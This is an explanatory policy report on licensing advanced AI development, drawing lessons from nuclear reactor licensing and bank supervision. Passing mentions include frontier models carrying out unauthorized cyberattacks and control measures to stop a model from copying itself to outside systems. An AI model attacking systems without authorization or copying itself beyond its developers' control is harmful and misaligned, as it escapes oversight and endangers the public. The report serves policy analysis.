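# Licensing the Development of Advanced AI: Precedents, Design and the Case for Starting with a First Version

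## What a license is, and why one has been proposed for AI

A license is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The authority can attach conditions to the license and can revoke it. Governments license many activities that can badly hurt bystanders, including air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites these examples when it considers licensing AI.

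Since 2023, legislators, researchers and the heads of some AI companies have proposed requiring companies to get a license to build or release the most capable AI models. Congress has not enacted such a law. People disagree about whether a license is the right tool and about when to adopt one. Some would pass a small law now and revise it as knowledge improves, while others would wait until researchers know better how to test the models and what standard the models should meet.

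### What sets a license apart

Driving shows how a license works. A person must pass tests of eyesight, knowledge and skill before driving alone on a public road. The state may restrict the license to daylight hours or require glasses, and it may suspend the license after a drunk-driving offense. Someone who drives without a license breaks the law even if they harm nobody and drive better than most license holders.

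The same driver lives under other rules that involve no permission. Registration is a duty to tell the authority who is doing what: an owner registers a car, and the state learns whose it is without judging whether the owner can drive. A disclosure duty obliges someone to give information to customers or the public, as when a seller must state the mileage of a used car. Certification, in the sense that matters here, is voluntary. An advanced-driving school may test a driver and issue a certificate, and the certificate may lower the insurance premium, but its absence keeps no one off the road. (Aviation uses the word for something stricter: the "type certification" of aircraft by the US Federal Aviation Administration is compulsory.)

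Penalties and liability apply only after something has gone wrong. A driver needs nobody's consent to set off, and the police can fine him for speeding only once they catch him. Penalties can still be severe. A regulator can publish offenders' names, fine them or shut them out of a market. Anderljung and colleagues note that regulators can even bar people from activities that never required authorization: the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar a person from serving as a director or officer of a publicly traded company. Liability is a debt to the victim that arises only once someone is hurt, as when a driver injures a pedestrian and owes the pedestrian compensation. Smith (2024) argues in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that licensing appeals to people because a license can govern how a company trains and releases a model before any harm has occurred.

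A driver's license covers a person for any trip in any ordinary car, whereas approval regulation applies to a single product or project. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for AI that borrows from aircraft certification, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. An AI law could require a license for the company, approval for each model, or both.

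Political proposals use the word "licensing" loosely, and a law with that word in its title may create only a duty to register. A regime is a license if a company breaks the law by going ahead before the authority has answered.

### The six parts of a licensing regime

Every licensing regime has six working parts, and most disagreements about an AI license concern one of them.

1. What triggers the duty. Taking a car onto a public road does; driving a tractor around one's own field does not. For AI the trigger could be the size of a training run, a dangerous capability or a public release.
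2. Who applies. On the road it is the person at the wheel, whoever owns or built the car. For AI it could be the company that trains the model, the company that offers it to customers, or the owner of the data center.
3. What the applicant must show. A learner shows adequate eyesight, knowledge of the rules and control of the car.
4. Who decides. An examiner who answers to the state passes or fails the learner. The driving school, which wants its customers to pass, has no vote.
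5. What supervision follows. Police watch the roads, and the license expires unless the holder renews it.
6. How the holder loses permission. Offenses lead to suspension or revocation, usually with a chance to appeal.

The parts of a driver licensing system depend on one another. A demanding road test does little good if the police never stop anyone, and the authority can't use its power to revoke licenses if it never learns of offenses. It also helps that examiners broadly agree on what competent driving looks like and can observe it in under an hour. It is harder to say whether anyone can assess an AI model in the same way, and answering that requires some account of what such a model is.

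### How companies make and use a frontier model

An advanced AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes them as parameters that scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons and so determine how an input becomes an output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model, so the theft of weights is a serious matter, and a company that publishes them, making the model "open-weight", cannot recall them.

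Training sets a model's weights. Smith explains that the weights begin as random values, and at that point the model can do nothing. The developer then runs enormous amounts of data through the model on a cluster that typically holds thousands of specialized chips, adjusting the weights until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Engineers measure training compute as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the run uses. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at more than $100 million each, so few companies can afford to compete. Models at or near the highest capability of their time are called frontier models, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers.

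Deployment means making a model available to users outside the company, whether through a website, through a connection that other firms' software can use, or by publishing the weights. Internal use means running the model inside the company that made it, including for AI research, whether or not it is later deployed. The boundary between the two is not always clear. Companies commonly try a model out on paid testers and their own staff before a wide release, as Anderljung and colleagues observe, and some models may never go on general sale. A rule that applied only at deployment would not cover anything that happens before it.

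An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test for a dangerous capability, evaluators define the behavior they fear, such as useful help with making a biological weapon, and then try every way they can think of to draw it out. If they succeed, they have shown that the model has the capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a cleverer prompt, further training or access to other software may later bring it out. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of evaluation was in its infancy and that even leading developers were finding new capabilities and safety problems after deployment. It is not clear that this has improved. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says that oversight is becoming harder as models become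 more powerful. Her institute favors compulsory audits, but the difficulty she describes also troubles opponents of licensing, who ask what a regulator would be approving.

### The case for and against permission in advance

Fines and damages work when the wrongdoer can pay for the harm and the prospect of paying makes him careful. An insured driver can compensate most victims, but a company whose model helped someone start an epidemic could not. Once the damages exceed everything the company owns, a larger disaster costs it nothing more, so the threat of liability is weaker for the worst cases. Nor can a court order retrieve stolen weights. The company also knows how it trained the model, what its tests found and what went wrong, while the public and the government mostly do not. *Certified Safe* counts this imbalance among the main reasons for approval in advance. A license makes the company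 produce the evidence to get approval, whereas a system of penalties requires the authority to discover a breach before it can act. Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably in training and stay unnoticed, so if nobody has obliged a developer to check for them, it is risky to rely on its good intentions.

The first objection to licensing is delay. A useful product helps nobody while it waits for approval, and a rule written for one generation of models may fit the next one badly and still be hard to change. Anderljung and colleagues, though sympathetic to regulation, warn of this "ossification" and of burdens that would slow research on AI reliability and safety. The second objection is error. An authority with too few experts will refuse some safe models and approve some dangerous ones, and its approval may reassure people who should stay worried.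 The third objection is that licensing favors incumbents. A large company can spread the cost of an application over its revenue and a new one cannot, and a regulator that depends on the industry for its knowledge may come to share the industry's views. Smith supports licensing but concedes that sprawling or overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies.

### The proposals of 2023

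Two witnesses proposed licensing AI to the US Senate in the spring of 2023. On April 19 Jason Matheny, who headed the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, told a subcommittee of the Armed Services Committee that "we need a licensing regime", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He was mostly concerned with security, and wanted the government to be able to stop models above a certain size and capability from being freely shared and to require security guarantees before deployment. When Senator Mike Rounds asked the witnesses about a recent open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Matheny answered that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible", according to the committee's transcript. He saw licensing as a way for democracies to continue developing AI and keep their lead, with guardrails.

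Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified to a Judiciary subcommittee on May 16. He proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. His proposal covered the development of models as well as their release. BigDATAwire (2023) reported that some AI experts applauded it and other people disdained it. The objection that licensing favors incumbents applied, since OpenAI was already at the frontier and would have been among the first license holders. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it does not show that the proposal was wrong.

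The most careful early treatment of licensing was a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues from research institutes, universities and AI companies. They wanted expert bodies to develop safety standards, and developers to register and report so that regulators could see what they were doing. To make companies comply, they considered voluntary certification, which they expected to be insufficient by itself; a supervisory authority that detects and punishes breaches; and a license. They thought a license was justified only for "the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They wrote that requiring one for the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

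They also separated a license to deploy from a license to develop. A deployment license would resemble the rule for medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. Development licenses are rarer, but they saw one as a useful complement, because a thief can steal a model before its release and a company can use a model heavily without ever releasing it. They had precedents for licensing development. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

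In a shorter summary of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which has the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether a licensing regime was "warranted and feasible right now". They also disclosed that employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had helped to write the paper, and said it was healthy to be suspicious for that reason. The paper supports licensing only if it is warranted and feasible, so anyone who cites it for a law today has to argue that licensing is now both.

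In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. The text from Blumenthal's office calls for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. Developers would still be liable for harm, and injured people would have a right to sue.

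This covered far more than Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, including a model already on the market and a whole class of uses that have little to do with the frontier. The framework also lacks some of the six parts. It specifies who applies, who decides and what the applicant must show, but it sets no measurable trigger and doesn't say how a company would lose its license.

### Retreat and return

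Official opinion then moved the other way. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his testimony two years earlier. The Trump administration was trying to remove AI rules, including state rules, that it saw as obstacles in a race with China. Concern revived in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Unauthorized cyberattacks by frontier models and warnings from industry leaders followed. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. President Trump still favors "self-policing"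 by the industry. But when Senator Adam Schiff proposed requiring approval before advanced models are released, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that his bill would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

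## How nuclear power plants are licensed

In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an agency led by five commissioners. Congress set it up in 1974 to take over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The system has all six parts of a licensing regime, and several of them are changing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, and by November 2026 the agency had replaced some and proposed to replace many more.

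### Permission to build, then permission to run

Kemmerer Unit 1, in Wyoming, shows how a new plant goes through licensing. Its developer, TerraPower, applied in March 2024 to build a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, whereas every commercial reactor now running in the United States is cooled by water. TerraPower took the older, two-step route, known as Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations, under which a company needs a construction permit first and an operating license later.

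The main document in the application is a safety analysis report. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, it describes the reactor's design and the site, analyzes hypothetical accidents, and sets out the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. Engineers choose a set of "design-basis events", such as a burst coolant pipe, and show by calculation that the plant would withstand each one. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that these events determine which pumps, valves and cables need the most stringent treatment and what they must be able to do. The NRC wrote much of Part 50 with water-cooled reactors in mind. TerraPower therefore used a newer method to choose its events, and that method later became part of the rules for advanced reactors, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300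 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

NRC staff first check that an application is complete enough to review, then put it on the docket. They examine the surrounding population, the risk of earthquakes and floods, the design, the plant's expected response to accidents, the applicant's technical qualifications, routine radioactive discharges and the emergency plans. They publish their findings in a safety evaluation report, and review the environmental effects separately. Meanwhile the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts independent of the staff, meets with the applicant and reports to the commissioners.

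The law also requires a hearing before the NRC grants a construction permit. For decades, the commissioners or a licensing board used this hearing to consider whether the staff's completed review had been adequate. Members of the public could petition for a separate, contested hearing to challenge a specific safety or environmental issue. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) notes that Kemmerer's mandatory hearing followed a procedure that the NRC revised in 2024. The NRC granted the permit early in 2026, the first in decades for a commercial advanced reactor.

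TerraPower may now build the plant but needs an operating license to run it. To get one, it must submit a final safety analysis report with the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the advisory committee then review the plant again, and a hearing takes place only if someone with an interest at stake asks for one. By then the company will have spent so much money that a refusal would be ruinous, and the regulator would find it hard to consider one.

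### A combined license and the checks before fuel

In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, Part 52, to settle more questions before construction. Under it, a company can get a combined license that covers both building and operating a plant. The company can use a certified design, which is a standard plant design that the NRC has approved by rule without reference to any site. It can also get a location approved in advance through an early site permit. When the company applies for its combined license, the NRC does not reopen issues it resolved in either process.

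Because the NRC decides whether to grant the license before the plant is built, the license must specify how to verify that the company built what it promised. It lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with a criterion for passing, such as a pump delivering a stated flow of water. The company carries them out, and the NRC authorizes operation only after verifying that the plant has met every criterion. At least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel, the agency publishes a notice, and opponents can then get a hearing only by showing that the plant has missed a criterion or will miss one.

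The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took this route. It gave their owners an early answer but also fixed many design details, some of which they could change during construction only with the NRC's approval. The NRC now thinks some of the changes the builders had to request "may not have been important to safety". It proposes to let companies depart from more of those details without an exemption.

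### Estimating the chance of an accident

A plant that can survive a list of chosen accidents may still suffer one that it can't. Engineers estimate how likely that is with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they draw a tree of the equipment and human actions that would have to work, and estimate how often each would fail. Multiplying along a branch gives the frequency of that sequence of events. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the reactor's core gives the core damage frequency.

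Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 50 years, all its backup generators fail in 1 such case in 200, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in 1 case in 10. These numbers are invented, but the real calculation works the same way: 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year, or one damaged core per 100,000 years of operation from this sequence alone.

The NRC has long used 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark for the total frequency of core damage. With 100 reactors at that frequency, the expected number of core-damage events is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 a year, or an average of one per century. The chance of at least one event in any 30-year period would be about 26 percent. Core damage does not necessarily cause a disaster outside the plant, because the containment building may hold. Engineers therefore also calculate the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material.

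The operating record is a weak check on these totals. American reactors had accumulated almost 4,000 years of operation by the end of 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, one would expect 0.4 core-damage events in that time. There has been one, at Three Mile Island in 1979, not counting the partial melting of fuel at Fermi 1, a small prototype, in 1966. With one event in 4,000 years, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700 a year.

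Engineers can estimate how often individual parts fail, because generators are tested thousands of times and power lines go down often enough to count. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) multiplies these failure probabilities to estimate the chance of an accident, so the result is only as reliable as the assumptions about which failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled backup generators at several reactors. A PRA that treated the generator failures as independent would have made that outcome look almost impossible.

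### Supervision after the license

The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating plant. They watch the work day by day and report back, so the agency doesn't depend on what the company chooses to tell it.

When it can, the NRC grades each fault inspectors find by how much it raised the core damage frequency. Green means an increase of less than 1 in a million per year, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and red more than that. The agency uses other criteria for faults that do not fit this calculation, including many in emergency planning. Findings worse than green generally lead to extra inspections. The NRC can also fine the company and suspend or revoke its license. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

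A license holder may alter its plant without prior approval if the change would cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. For larger changes, it must apply for a license amendment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed letting companies use the results of probabilistic risk assessments to show that a change is small enough to need no prior approval.

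The regulator is also limited in how it can change the requirements for plants it has already licensed. Under the "backfit" rule, it can impose a new requirement only if doing so would substantially improve safety and the improvement justifies the cost. This test does not apply when the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to make a plant comply with existing rules. Certified designs have a similar protection. These limits encourage investment, since an owner can rely on the terms of the license. They also make it harder to apply new knowledge to old plants, which matters for anyone who plans to pass a licensing law early and strengthen it later.

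An initial operating license lasts up to 40 years. The NRC says Congress chose that limit for "antitrust and financial reasons", not because reactors become unsafe at 40. Renewals have run for 20 years at a time, but the NRC now proposes renewals of up to 40 years. To renew a license, an owner must show how it will manage aging in the plant's structures and equipment. Most American reactors are running past their first 40 years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

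### Review times and fees

According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a group that wants faster reviews, the NRC estimated in 2021 that a combined license for a new design would take three to four years and that the two steps of Part 50 would take six to seven years in total. Those estimates assumed a good application.

Actual licensing times depend on what the company applies for. Southern Nuclear applied for the Vogtle combined license in March 2008 and got it in February 2012, just under four years later. Kemmerer's construction permit took about two years, and the plant still needs an operating license. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for certification of its first design at the end of 2016. The NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, but the NRC did not issue the certification rule until January 2023. Renewals are quicker. The NRC reviewed the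 Robinson plant's second renewal in less than 12 months, its fastest review of a second renewal.

Applicants pay the NRC by the hour for its review. The full rate was $318 in fiscal year 2025, and the NRC introduced a reduced rate of $148 for advanced reactors in October 2025. A review that took 50,000 staff hours would cost $15.9 million at the full rate and $7.4 million at the reduced one. Preparing the application can cost far more. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million on its certification application, mostly on the engineering and testing behind the documents. Lower review fees would not reduce that expense much unless the regulator also accepted less evidence.

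### What has changed since May 2025

In the order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), Trump wrote that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorized 133 reactors that companies went on to complete, but that only two of those authorized since had entered commercial operation. He blamed the commission for guarding against the most remote risks without considering the harm its caution did, and for charging by the hour. The history of Vogtle suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Licensing there took four years, and the first of the two reactors entered service more than eleven years after that.

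The order limited the NRC to 18 months for decisions on new reactors and one year for decisions on keeping existing ones running. Caps on the agency's hourly fees are supposed to enforce these limits, since it would stop earning money from a late review. The NRC proposed such caps in March 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), and its new fee rule took effect in August.

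Part 53, the first new set of licensing rules for reactors since 1989, took effect on April 29, 2026. Congress had asked for such rules in 2019, well before Trump's order. Developers can use Part 53 or stay with the older routes (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, 2026). Part 53 applies to any type of reactor and relies more on each design's risk analysis, so the developer of a sodium-cooled plant no longer has to seek exemptions from rules for water-cooled ones.

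The NRC has also changed the mandatory hearing. Under its *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the staff will hold it as a public meeting near the site, about 30 days after docketing an application. The NRC argues that this gives residents a say they lacked in the old format, and that a formal second look at the staff's work is unnecessary. Both points have some merit, but a meeting held before the review begins can't reveal mistakes in it.

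Contested hearings remain, with deadlines of 18, 12 or 6 months depending on the complexity of the case. They can start before the staff have finished their work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Another rule, completed in October, lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. In November the NRC narrowed the advisory committee's work to what it considers legally necessary and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first, The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports.

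Much of the rewriting is unfinished. The order gave the NRC until November 23, 2026 to complete it, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists more than a dozen final rules for 2027. They include the 40-year renewals, a simpler license for very small reactors, and an end to the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable". The numerical exposure limits would stay, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

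The NRC says applicants must still meet the same safety standard, "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection. No plant licensed under Part 53 has run yet, so it is too early to know whether faster reviews will be as careful. One reason for worry is that the agency is doing more with fewer experienced people; Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

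The NRC has also become less independent of the White House, which in June 2025 dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term ran to 2029. Stein responds in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent of the rest of government, and that it most needs independence from the industry. That distinction is useful, but it is less reassuring when the White House and the industry want the same thing.

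### The British alternative

Britain relies less on detailed rules. The Office for Nuclear Regulation grants a license to a company for a particular site and attaches 36 standard conditions, which are much the same for a power station and a fuel factory. Most of them set a goal and leave the method to the operator. For instance, a condition may require "adequate arrangements" for maintenance, and the operator has to decide what arrangements are adequate, write them down and follow them. The operator must produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the plant is safe enough, and keep it up to date. The law requires the operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting a published standard may not be enough. Inspectors challenge the argument, and the regulator can withhold consent at chosen points, such as the start of construction or the first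 loading of fuel. The license has no fixed end date, but the operator reviews the whole safety case about every ten years. The regulator can license an unusual design this way without writing new rules, but it depends heavily on having inspectors who know enough to recognize when a plausible argument is unsound.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the NRC's construction permit and operating license as one template for approving AI. They compare a reactor's accident-prevention features to measures that isolate a model from outside networks and stop it from copying itself to outside systems. The two-step structure transfers fairly easily, since a regulator could approve a training run and then examine the finished model before approving its use. The reasons for requiring permission in advance are also much the same, because bystanders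 could be harmed and the company knows more than the regulator.

The evidence used to license a reactor is harder to transfer to AI. Engineers know that reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and that it melts if nothing removes the heat. They can calculate how fast that happens and test the equipment that prevents it. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation from a model's weights to predict what it will do in a situation its developers never tried. A reactor also stays where its owner built it. Inspectors could visit the data center needed for a large training run, but the finished weights are a file that someone could copy and run elsewhere.

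There is also no estimate of accident frequency for frontier models comparable to the one for nuclear reactors. The reactor estimate is uncertain, but it is based on long records of similar parts, whereas a new model may behave differently from the last one and people may deliberately misuse it. Nuclear regulators also face deliberate attacks, and the NRC deals with them by describing an attacker that a plant must be able to defeat, without having to estimate how often attacks will occur. An AI regulator could do something similar for the theft of model weights.

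Ordinary administrative procedure may also be too slow for AI, as Mark and Scher warn. A review as long as Kemmerer's would outlast more than one generation of frontier models.

Regulators licensed reactors before they had good estimates of risk. Dozens of American reactors already had licenses when the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) appeared in 1975. Until then, regulators had relied on wide engineering margins, containment buildings and distance from cities. Distance would not protect people from an AI model that can be used over the internet.

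## How banks are licensed and supervised

A bank also needs permission before it opens. Its regulators judge the founders, their money and their plan, rather than a reactor design, and then supervise the bank for as long as it exists. Depositors can't see whether a bank's loans are sound, and when one bank fails, frightened customers may pull their money out of others.

Americans call a bank's license a charter. A national bank gets its charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department. States issue charters too, so founders can choose between the two systems.

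### From a business plan to a charter

The OCC's *Charters* (2021), a booklet in its licensing manual, guides founders through the federal process. The organizing group must have at least five people, who normally become the first board of directors. They choose a chief executive and usually have to meet OCC staff before filing. Their application depends heavily on a business plan, which has to show how the bank will succeed in its chosen market, what risks it will run, and which people and systems will control those risks. The OCC treats the plan as evidence of the founders' ability and may deny an application because the plan is poor.

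The OCC also considers whether the bank will have enough capital for its plans, whether it can reasonably expect to make a profit, and whether its managers have relevant experience. Founders need a personal history of "responsibility, honesty, and integrity" and should invest an amount of their own money that is reasonable for their means. If an established company sponsors the bank, the OCC examines that company's record and may require it to promise financial support.

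The OCC has to judge whether a team is competent and a plan realistic, even though people can disagree about both. These judgments are unlike a calculation of core damage frequency. The OCC looks for "a reasonable chance of success" and does not guarantee the outcome. Some mistakes are tolerable because deposit insurance protects most customers and examiners keep checking the bank after it is licensed.

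If the OCC is satisfied, it grants preliminary approval, which lets the founders organize the bank but not do any banking. They then hire staff, prepare premises, write policies and raise the rest of the capital. They have 12 months to raise the capital and 18 months to open, unless the OCC grants an extension. If the approval expires, they must return the cash that investors paid for shares. The OCC examines the bank before it opens, and issues the charter only when the founders have finished organizing it. *Standard Requirements*, an older OCC template, told founders that they could lose the approval if they changed their plan during this period without clearing it first.

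The two steps resemble a reactor's construction permit and operating license. But a bank regulator can refuse more easily at the second step, because a small bank's founders have usually spent millions of dollars by then, while a reactor's owner has spent billions.

### Deposit insurance as a separate permission

A bank that wants to offer insured deposits also needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the government body that repays depositors when a bank fails, ordinarily up to $250,000 each. The founders apply for insurance and the charter at the same time. According to the FDIC's *Applications* (2025), a chapter of its manual for examiners, the law sets seven factors for the decision, and the FDIC gives most weight to management and capital when the bank is new. FDIC staff do their own field investigation.

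The OCC and the FDIC ask many of the same questions, so founders spend extra time answering them. The duplication is useful because the FDIC's fund pays if the bank fails, which gives the FDIC its own reason to refuse a weak applicant. A holding company that will own the bank generally needs approval from the Federal Reserve as well. Any of these agencies can turn founders down, and few founders have applied since new charters became rare after 2010.

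### The British restricted license

During the organizing period, investors hesitate to pay for computer systems and staff until the bank has a license, and regulators hesitate to license a bank that has neither. Since 2013, British regulators have offered a solution called mobilisation. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, authorizes the bank while it is still unfinished but restricts what it may do, usually by capping its deposits at £50,000 across all customers. That is less than the £120,000 that British deposit insurance covers for a single customer of an ordinary bank.

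The bank normally has up to 12 months to finish its systems and hiring and raise its remaining capital. It then asks the regulators to lift the cap. Monzo, an app-based bank, got its restricted license in August 2016 and was free of the restrictions by April 2017. Revolut, a much larger financial company, got a restricted license in July 2024 and was still operating under it more than a year later.

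The cap works well for banks because it limits how much depositors can lose. A bank holding £50,000 of deposits cannot lose more than £50,000 of its depositors' money. Limiting the number of people who use an AI model would protect the public less well, because one user might be enough to cause a disaster.

### Examinations and ratings

Once a bank is open, examiners review its loans, accounts and controls at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Teams of examiners monitor the largest banks all year. When examiners find a problem, they notify the bank in writing that it must correct it, and they mark the most serious problems for immediate attention.

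Examiners also rate the bank on six components, known as CAMELS: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. Each rating runs from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). A seventh, composite rating sums up the bank's condition. Examiners can give great weight to one dangerous weakness when they set it, because it is not an average of the other six.

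The ratings are confidential. If a regulator announced that a bank's liquidity was deficient, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and make the announcement come true. But customers and investors can't react to a bad rating they never see, or ask why the regulator hasn't acted on it, so the pressure to act has to come from inside the agency or from the law.

### When a bank's capital falls

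Congress supplied some of that pressure in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which sets out what a bank and its regulator must do as the bank's capital falls. The FDIC (2024) describes the system's purpose as early intervention in problem banks. Without such a rule, a regulator is tempted to give a weak bank another few months, and the bank's losses may grow in the meantime.

Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors do. Regulators weight the bank's assets by risk and compare its capital with the total. Cash counts as zero, many home mortgages at half their value, and an ordinary business loan in full. The method comes from the Basel accords, a series of international agreements on bank capital.

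Suppose a national bank has $1 billion of risk-weighted assets and $110 million of capital, for a total risk-based capital ratio of 11 percent. The federal regulation *Prompt Corrective Action* (eCFR, 2013) classifies the bank as "well capitalized" if this ratio is at least 10 percent, three other capital ratios also pass, and the bank is not under an order to hold a particular level of capital. The rules then require little of the bank, except that it may not pay a dividend that would make it undercapitalized.

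The bank now writes off $22 million of business loans. This leaves it with $88 million of capital against $978 million of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 9 percent. It is now "adequately capitalized", assuming its other ratios are high enough. It must notify the OCC within 15 days of an event that would lower its category, and the OCC must decide whether to change the category. Nobody is required to rescue or restrain the bank yet, though separate rules limit its dividends and require it to get an FDIC waiver before it takes deposits through brokers.

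Once losses total $43 million, the ratio is 7 percent and the bank is "undercapitalized". Under *Title 12* of the U.S. Code, it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, with targets for each year, and the OCC generally has 60 days to decide on the plan. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's total assets. The bank may grow from one quarter to the next only if the OCC has accepted the plan and the growth fits it. It also needs approval to open a branch, buy another company or enter a new line of business, and the OCC must monitor it closely.

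At $63 million of losses the ratio is 5 percent, and the bank is "significantly undercapitalized". The bank may not pay its senior executives a bonus or raise their pay without written permission. The OCC must choose at least one measure from a list in the statute. It can make the bank sell new shares, shrink, stop a risky activity or hold a new election for its board, and it can have directors and executives dismissed. The law presumes that the OCC will force a sale of shares or a merger, limit the interest the bank pays on deposits and restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies. The OCC may leave one of these out only if it determines that the measure would not help.

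The last category, "critically undercapitalized", depends on a different ratio. A bank enters it when its tangible equity, a strict measure of the owners' money, falls to 2 percent of total assets or less. The regulator then has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes the bank away from its owners, or explain in writing why another course would be better. The FDIC must agree to the alternative, and the regulator must justify it again every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized about nine months after entering the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception for banks that are recovering.

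After losses equal to about 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets, this bank has fallen from the top category to one in which the government can dismiss its managers. The system also limits the disruption from closing a bank. The FDIC often sells a failed bank to a healthy one over a weekend, and most customers can use their accounts on Monday.

These rules depend on a bank's reported capital, which can be out of date because a loan may go bad months before the bank records the loss. The regulator may therefore treat a bank as if it were one category lower when it finds the bank unsafe or when the bank has not corrected a poor rating, but it must first give the bank notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

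### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It had a California charter, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised it together with the state's regulator. Its assets grew from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion in a few years. The growth came mostly from deposits too large to be fully insured, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

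Prompt corrective action had never started because SVB still counted as well capitalized. Accounting rules allowed the bank to carry most of its bonds at cost if it said it would hold them to maturity, so its capital ratios did not reflect the losses. Even if regulators had treated it as one category lower, it would have been adequately capitalized, where regulators have very few obligations. Any early action had to come from the examiners' judgment.

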